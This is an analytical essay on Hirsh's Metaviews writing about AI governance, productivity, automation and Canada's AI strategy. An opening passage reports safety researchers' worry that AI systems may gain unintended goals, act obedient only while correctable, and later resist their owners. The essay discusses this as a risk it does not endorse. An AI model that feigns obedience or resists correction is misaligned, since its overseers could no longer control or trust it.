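Hirsh's remarks closest to the AI risk debate point in different directions, and they are not enough to place him in a camp. He told Hood that the fallacy in the ideology of AI is "that it thinks", which might suggest that he has little fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In issue 298, though, he writes that the wealthy are deploying "systems that they themselves do not understand", a criticism that a safety researcher could also make. He is unfriendly to accelerationists in the subtitle of his 2024 slowdown issue, but people can oppose that movement without wanting a pause. Metaviews also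 sells briefings that help organisations win staff support for "trustworthy adoption" of AI.

Hirsh's published argument about Mythos concerns which people and institutions have the model, hear about it first and can pay. Many safety researchers worry instead that nobody, including the owners of advanced AI, may be able to control it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discusses this worry in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He says AI companies "grow" their systems rather than building them part by part, as engineers build a bridge. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers until the system does well on its tasks. Engineers don't write the system's goals and can't reliably read them off afterwards, so it may acquire drives that its makers never intended. In another episode of Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, from the same institute,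 adds that if people can't inspect a system's goals, they can't easily tell whether it is safe or only appears obedient. A system might behave well only while people can correct it. It would then matter much less whether a company, a state or a co-operative owned it.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research at the University of Toronto helped make modern AI possible, is the best-known Canadian to warn about the risks of AI. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, recounts how he left Google in 2023 and began a campaign to warn governments, companies and the public.

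The case for Hirsh's focus holds even if AI never escapes human control, because a perfectly obedient system is also dangerous if it obeys only a few people. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview on AI and extreme concentrations of power, describes three dynamics that make one another worse. People lose their economic importance and with it their ability to resist, confusion about what is true keeps them from noticing, and a small group finds it easier to seize power. AI could give that group the productive power of millions of workers without needing the cooperation of people who might refuse. Nearly everyone would lose from this, including some of today's elites, but they may still fail to prevent it because people with a shared interest often don't act together, especially when they don't see the danger in time. Hirsh can also point out that Anthropic has already decided who could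 prepare for Mythos, and didn't need a superintelligence to do so.

The two concerns can lead to opposite policies. People who mainly fear concentrated ownership have reason to want capable models distributed as widely as possible, but those who fear that nobody can control the models have reason to prevent this, because no one could recall a dangerous model once thousands of people had copies. Much therefore depends on whether researchers learn to control these systems before the systems become powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

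Neither concern replaces the other. Bourgon's episode covers chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and an agreement between the US and China. Each of these needs an authority strong enough to enforce it, and Hirsh would ask who holds that authority and how others can challenge it. The same problem arises when Bourgon discusses who should steer a superintelligence, even if researchers could make it safe. The June order illustrates both concerns on a small scale. The models went offline because Anthropic complied, so the shutdown offers little reassurance about a future system that resists its owners. The government also used its power over the models to sort people by nationality.

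## Automation, work and democratic control

Hirsh's main argument about automation is that better machines add little when the people using them are worn out. He makes it in *Solving the Productivity Paradox*, issue 248 of the Metaviews newsletter, published on 25 November 2025. His remedy is care, meaning the daily work and institutions that keep people well and hold communities together, such as childcare, elder care, libraries and parks.

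### The productivity paradox

Hirsh starts from a puzzle known as the productivity paradox. Computers, sensors and networks have improved exponentially for four decades, yet growth in productivity, roughly what workers produce in an hour, has slowed or stopped in rich countries. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

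Hirsh thinks the erosion of care is holding the gains back. He lists burnout, inequality and rising poverty in many countries as signs of this. He argues that people who lack rest, good food or support can't produce much, however powerful their tools. Institutions then buy technology as a substitute for care. Hospitals install sophisticated diagnostic tools but fail to support exhausted nurses, and schools adopt learning platforms while cutting the staff who know the students.

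Hirsh writes that "care is a multiplier." He gives no formula, so the numbers in this example are invented and not his. Suppose that output per hour is 100 times a score for tools times a score for care, and that both scores start at 1. If tools improve by 25% while care weakens by 20%, output stays at 100 (100 × 1.25 × 0.80). Restoring care to its old level would then raise output to 125 with the same tools. This may be why Hirsh expects productivity to rise "not gradually, but rapidly" once societies invest in care.

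The same arithmetic poses a problem for the argument. For output to stay flat, care must keep falling as long as tools keep improving. If care fell once and then stayed low, output would drop and then start growing again. Hirsh treats slow growth and low productivity as the same thing.

The sizes don't match either, because computing power that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold in forty, and no believable decline in care could cancel that. Most of the extra power can't have reached production, perhaps because a faster chip does little for someone who lays bricks or bathes patients. That would slow productivity growth whether or not care had declined.

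### Other explanations

Hirsh mentions four of the usual explanations for flat productivity and sets them aside. Statistics may miss the value of new services, benefits may take years to arrive, good tools may spread slowly from leading firms to the rest, and organisations may fail to change how they work. He says these explanations place the answer inside the technology. The last one doesn't, since a hospital that buys new software but keeps its old paper forms has a management problem. Hirsh also opens the issue by saying that "we're measuring the wrong things". If so, a flat productivity figure is weak evidence that care has collapsed.

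History gives some support to the idea of a delay. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, several years after Solow's remark, and slowed again about a decade later. Businesses may have needed those years to reorganise around computers. To explain the same pattern, Hirsh would have to show that care improved in the 1990s and then got worse.

Canada is another hard case for Hirsh. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2025), citing Accenture, Canada had almost no productivity growth between 2015 and 2024, while the American rate was 15 times higher. The multiple exaggerates the gap because Canada's rate was so close to zero. Still, Canada has universal public health insurance and the United States doesn't, so on a simple version of the care argument, Canada's productivity should have grown faster. Hirsh could answer that care includes relationships and community support, which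 health insurance doesn't supply. He would then need a way to measure care separately from productivity, because otherwise every slowdown would count as proof that care had declined.

The institute worries instead about slow adoption. It cites a study that ranked Canada 20th among OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, for business use of AI. The ranking uses 2021 data, from before ChatGPT, so it can't explain much of the lost decade. The institute, however, sees it as part of an older pattern.

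Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing workplaces that have the same tools but different staffing, sick leave or childcare. If care is a multiplier, improving it should raise output per hour, and the gain should be largest where the tools are best. If slow adoption is the main problem, output should rise when a firm takes up new tools and reorganises around them, even if care doesn't change. Governments create useful comparisons when they expand childcare in one region before another. Researchers would have to measure output per hour, because childcare also lets more parents take jobs, which raises total output without making anyone more productive.

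Hirsh calls care the "highest-return investment a society can make" but does not estimate the return. People can want good elder care for its own sake, but anyone who recommends it as the solution to low productivity needs that estimate.

### Jobs and the farm

In these texts, Hirsh says more about how automation affects workers on the job than about how many it will replace. In the November 2025 issue, he writes that logistics companies rely on predictive software "while burning out workers whose tacit knowledge cannot be automated". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain from experience and can't fully put into words. Six months earlier, he wrote a speech for a fictional minister who says AI should help "nurses, not bosses".

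The evidence on job numbers was still mixed in the spring of 2026. The non-profit Alliance for Secure AI counted more than 101,000 AI-linked job losses in the US since February 2025, including 4,000 at the payments company Block, which cut 40% of its staff (Fortune, 2026). Oxford Economics, an advisory firm, doubted that companies were replacing many workers with AI and accused some of "AI washing", or blaming the technology for cuts they were making anyway. In May, The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), a podcast with the economist Alex Imas, noted that employment in software engineering was still growing. Testing what Hirsh wrote about burnout would instead require figures on workload, injuries and resignations among the people who kept their jobs.

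Hirsh's claim that tacit knowledge "cannot be automated" is too strong. AI systems learn from examples, so a company doesn't need workers to explain what they know if it can record enough of what they do. Recording is easy when the work is done on a computer and much harder in a field. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council, based on farm visits, interviews and focus groups, finds that fully automated harvesting of romaine lettuce remains highly unlikely because the work requires so much detail, skill and care. The essay uses "care" to mean careful handling, which is narrower than Hirsh's meaning, but the finding supports his doubts about replacing experienced workers.

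Hirsh also applies his farm test to automation, arguing in *Feeding Intelligence* that a farm "cannot be A/B tested" or rolled back. An A/B test gives two groups different versions of something and compares the results. A farmer who trusts a bad recommendation may lose a season, so Hirsh is right that mistakes are more serious on a farm than on a website. But researchers have compared treatments on neighbouring plots for more than a century, and that work contributed a great deal to modern experimental statistics. A farmer can likewise use an AI system on one field and compare the results with a field managed without it.

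In June 2025 Hirsh was building the Bakunin Bot, an open-source farm robot named after the Russian anarchist. He could supply the trial missing from issue 263 by recording the robot's breakdowns and the hours it saved over a season.

### A minister from another timeline

Hirsh's most detailed plan for governing AI is fictional. On 13 May 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney's government appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In *Solomon's Choice*, the law professor Michael Geist (2025) called the new post an unmistakable signal that Carney saw AI as a core part of economic strategy, but said it was far less certain what the government should do. On 14 May, Metaviews (2025) published issue 178, an invented minister's speech followed by an invented "AI Commons Act". Hirsh jokingly says he received the speech from a parallel dimension.

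The invented act treats AI as a commons, a resource that people own and govern together. It would place large language models, data collections and national computing that serve public purposes under public or co-operative ownership. A new Crown agency (a state-owned body) would run them and offer AI services to towns, First Nations, co-operatives and small businesses. National and regional citizens' assemblies would meet every year to guide policy, funding and ethics, and their decisions would bind the agency. The act has no rules for choosing the members or for settling disagreements between a regional assembly and the national one.

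The agency would also license every private AI system in Canada. This creates a conflict of interest, because the minister promises to "outbuild" private companies, and the agency doing the building would decide whether its competitors could operate. A separate regulator would solve the problem.

The act requires federal departments to use AI that enhances what staff can do rather than replacing them, and to design it with unions. A progressive tax on companies' profits from AI-driven automation would fund retraining and social programmes. The tax depends on knowing which profits came from automation. Companies can now benefit from attributing job cuts to AI, but the tax would give them a reason to attribute the cuts to something else.

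It is unclear how much of the plan Hirsh himself supports. Outside the fiction, he has argued for a commons and for public control of AI, so he probably supports those parts. It is safer to read the tax and the binding assemblies as suggestions for readers to debate.

### Prompts and roads

A month later, in *The Soft Coup of Vibe Coding* (2025), issue 204 of Metaviews, Hirsh discussed a much less official route to power. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write the code. Hirsh suggests that prompts, the instructions people give to such a system, are becoming "the new policies". The people who write them would decide how tools behave, without needing a programmer's training or anyone's permission. His examples include a mutual aid network with its own logistics AI and a prison abolition group with a chatbot on the justice system. He calls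 them "real and imagined" and doesn't say which are which.

Dash (2025) objects that nobody can make anything truly radical this way, because language models learn from what already exists. That seems too sweeping, since a prison abolition group can do something radical with ordinary code. Dash's more serious objection is that many people who use these tools don't understand the code they get, so they can't tell when it is insecure. Activists who organise on encrypted servers have more to lose from a security flaw than most people.

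Jin (2025), in *Vibe Coding, Interface Flattening*, describes how separate ways of operating a computer appear to merge into one conversation, while underneath, a chain of translation still connects the user's intention to the finished software. Whoever controls that chain can override a prompt. Hirsh recognises this, warning that the model is often proprietary and the infrastructure still centralised, and asking who trains the models and who audits the results. He calls for transparency and "shared stewardship" but proposes no body to provide them.

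Hirsh is much more practical about cars. Issue 270, which Metaviews (2026) published on 16 January, proposes an open national platform for self-driving vehicles. Companies would share certified standards and a core driving system, then specialise in areas such as snow clearing, farm vehicles or repairs. Hirsh contrasts this with the Avro Arrow, the fighter jet that the Canadian government cancelled in 1959. He thinks the Arrow failed because it had no wider industry around it.

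Hirsh proposes a national framework that would certify systems rather than companies, each for particular speeds, places and conditions. Certified operators would have to report incidents, and they and their systems would carry the legal liability instead of a nominal driver. This liability rule is the strongest of Hirsh's proposals because it makes someone who can prevent the harm responsible for it. Provinces, cities, transit authorities and Indigenous governments could use their buying power to support the standards.

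Hirsh also points to openpilot, open-source driving software from comma.ai, and wants amateur enthusiasts to test changes in a protected setting, with experimental modes kept apart from certified ones. He had already used the phrase "hacker democracy" in the title of issue 135, "Canada's Future as a Hacker Democracy", on 19 March 2025, and again in a subtitle that April.

Hirsh says control of the vehicle platform comes "not from command, but from coordination". Yet somebody has to decide which systems to approve and which updates reach cars on the road, and he doesn't say who. A bad update to a shared driving system could affect every manufacturer at once. He also complains that Canada treats policy as a matter for experts. Certifying the brakes on a driverless truck is surely work for experts, but the public could still set the acceptable level of risk and see the incident reports.

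### Canada's actual strategy

Carney introduced the real national strategy, "AI for All", in early June 2026. The Equity's *Trust AI, they say* (2026) quotes him asking whether AI will improve the lives of all Canadians "or benefit only a few". National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy* lists the plan's six pillars: protecting democracy, AI literacy, adoption by small and medium-sized businesses, technological sovereignty, economic development, and innovation. *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, from a consultancy that sells help with adoption, gives the target as 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12%.

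The strategy and Hirsh's fictional act both include a public AI supercomputer, which is an important overlap. Patricia Lattanzio (2026), a member of Parliament, writes that the government will invest in a new one to support Canada's competitiveness. In the act, a citizens' assembly could tell the agency running such a machine whom to serve first, whereas under the strategy the federal government decides, mainly by spending money and encouraging people to use AI.

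Critics say the strategy requires little of AI companies. *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It*, a commentary reposted by Unpublished, compares the strategy unfavourably with the AI bill proposed under the previous prime minister, Justin Trudeau. That bill was flawed but set some clear requirements for companies, while the new plan leaves stronger rules for later. Hadrian Mertins-Kirkwood of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives was among those who criticized the government's rush before the launch. *Canada's Government is Rushing AI Adoption*, from Tech Won't Save Us, criticizes Carney for being unable to describe how Canadians would benefit.

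Hirsh replied the same month in *Trust Cannot Be Automated*, issue 309 of Metaviews. He writes that trust is "the willingness to accept vulnerability", so a government that asks people to trust AI should first say what they are risking. He asks who becomes vulnerable, to whom and for what benefit, and whether those people can refuse, inspect the system or get protection if the promise fails. He adds that "participation is not the same as power", since training people to use a system gives them none of these powers.

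Hirsh's reading of the government's motive is fair. Unpublished's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* reports that Solomon had said "adoption moves at the speed of trust", and lists higher productivity among the hoped-for benefits. In November Hirsh had argued that more technology wouldn't fix productivity while care was weak. A hospital could test both views by giving some wards an AI system that writes up notes, others more nurses, and others both.

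The six questions also apply to the adoption briefings that Metaviews sells. That June, its home page described the briefings as being for teams that need to understand AI "before they can support it", which implies that staff will end up in favour. By Hirsh's test, a briefing should also leave staff free to say no to AI.

### The governed swarm

In *The Ecology of Intelligence* (Metaviews issue 288, early 2026), Hirsh describes his own system, a "governed swarm" in which many people and many AI agents work together. He observes that most tools for AI agents are designed for one user with many assistants.

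Each person has a personal agent that stores their preferences, permissions and memory. If a farmer in the network asked about drought, for example, their personal agent would pass the request to specialised agents. One might collect weather reports, another analyse them and a third draft a briefing, while a human editor decides what is worth publishing. Shared infrastructure carries information between the agents, and Metaviews, as steward, keeps the system working.

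Hirsh divides authority in the swarm into three kinds. Operational authority covers running the infrastructure and the agents. Epistemic authority is human judgment about which knowledge matters. Participatory authority lets members explore and contribute "without destabilizing the system". Much of this was still experimental when he wrote, and it took place in the newsletter's Signal group chat.

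Hirsh says that Metaviews remains accountable to its community, but he describes no vote, fixed term or other procedure for replacing it. Members can leave, which is a reasonable safeguard in a free group chat, but the steward's power could easily grow inside the swarm. Whoever runs the infrastructure can change what a personal agent is allowed to do, and may also end up judging which contributions are destabilising. Hirsh adds that members needn't understand the whole architecture. That makes the swarm easier to use, but members who don't understand it will find it harder to notice when the steward oversteps.

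The scholarly article *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* addresses a similar difficulty. It argues for technologies that communities govern themselves, but also examines recent failures of self-government among resistance movements, which evidently need rules about who decides even when their intentions are good.

The swarm would need large changes before it could govern public AI. Members of the group chat chose to join and broadly accept Hirsh's editorial judgment, but a person whose disability benefit depends on an AI system didn't choose it and can't leave. That person needs a right of appeal as well as a thoughtful editor. Citizens also disagree far more than the readers of one newsletter do about what knowledge matters. The binding assemblies in issue 178 would supply part of what is missing because they put somebody above the steward. However, the act gives them no stated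 power to dismiss the agency's leaders. Canadian voters can at least remove the government behind AI for All, which Hirsh doesn't mention when he criticises the strategy.

### Which decisions to keep

Hirsh gives organisations more cautious advice. In *The Human in the Loop*, Hirsh offers to teach leaders to sort decisions by their consequences, reversibility and need for judgment before handing any to AI. *The Agentic Turn* adds that organisations should build oversight early, or vendors, regulators or an avoidable failure will set the defaults for them.

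Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026), at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, give similar advice. They recommend automating routine decisions while a person watches for patterns. For consequential decisions, they want a named human "risk owner" with authority to improve the AI. At the telecoms company One New Zealand, marketing teams still review the audiences that AI selects before a campaign starts, and may give it more freedom as their confidence grows.

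Hirsh's question about reversibility is a useful addition because some routine decisions, such as sending an email, can't be reliably undone. His three tests can also conflict. Rejecting one job applicant has little effect on a large employer, which could reverse the decision the next day, but the applicant may lose a career and never learn why.

The result therefore depends on whose consequences count. Hirsh designed the talk for executives, boards, lawyers, technology leads and human resources staff. Under his fictional act, unions and members of the public would help design the AI systems that federal departments use. Neither the act nor the talk's outline gives an applicant to a private company any say in which decisions the employer hands over to AI.
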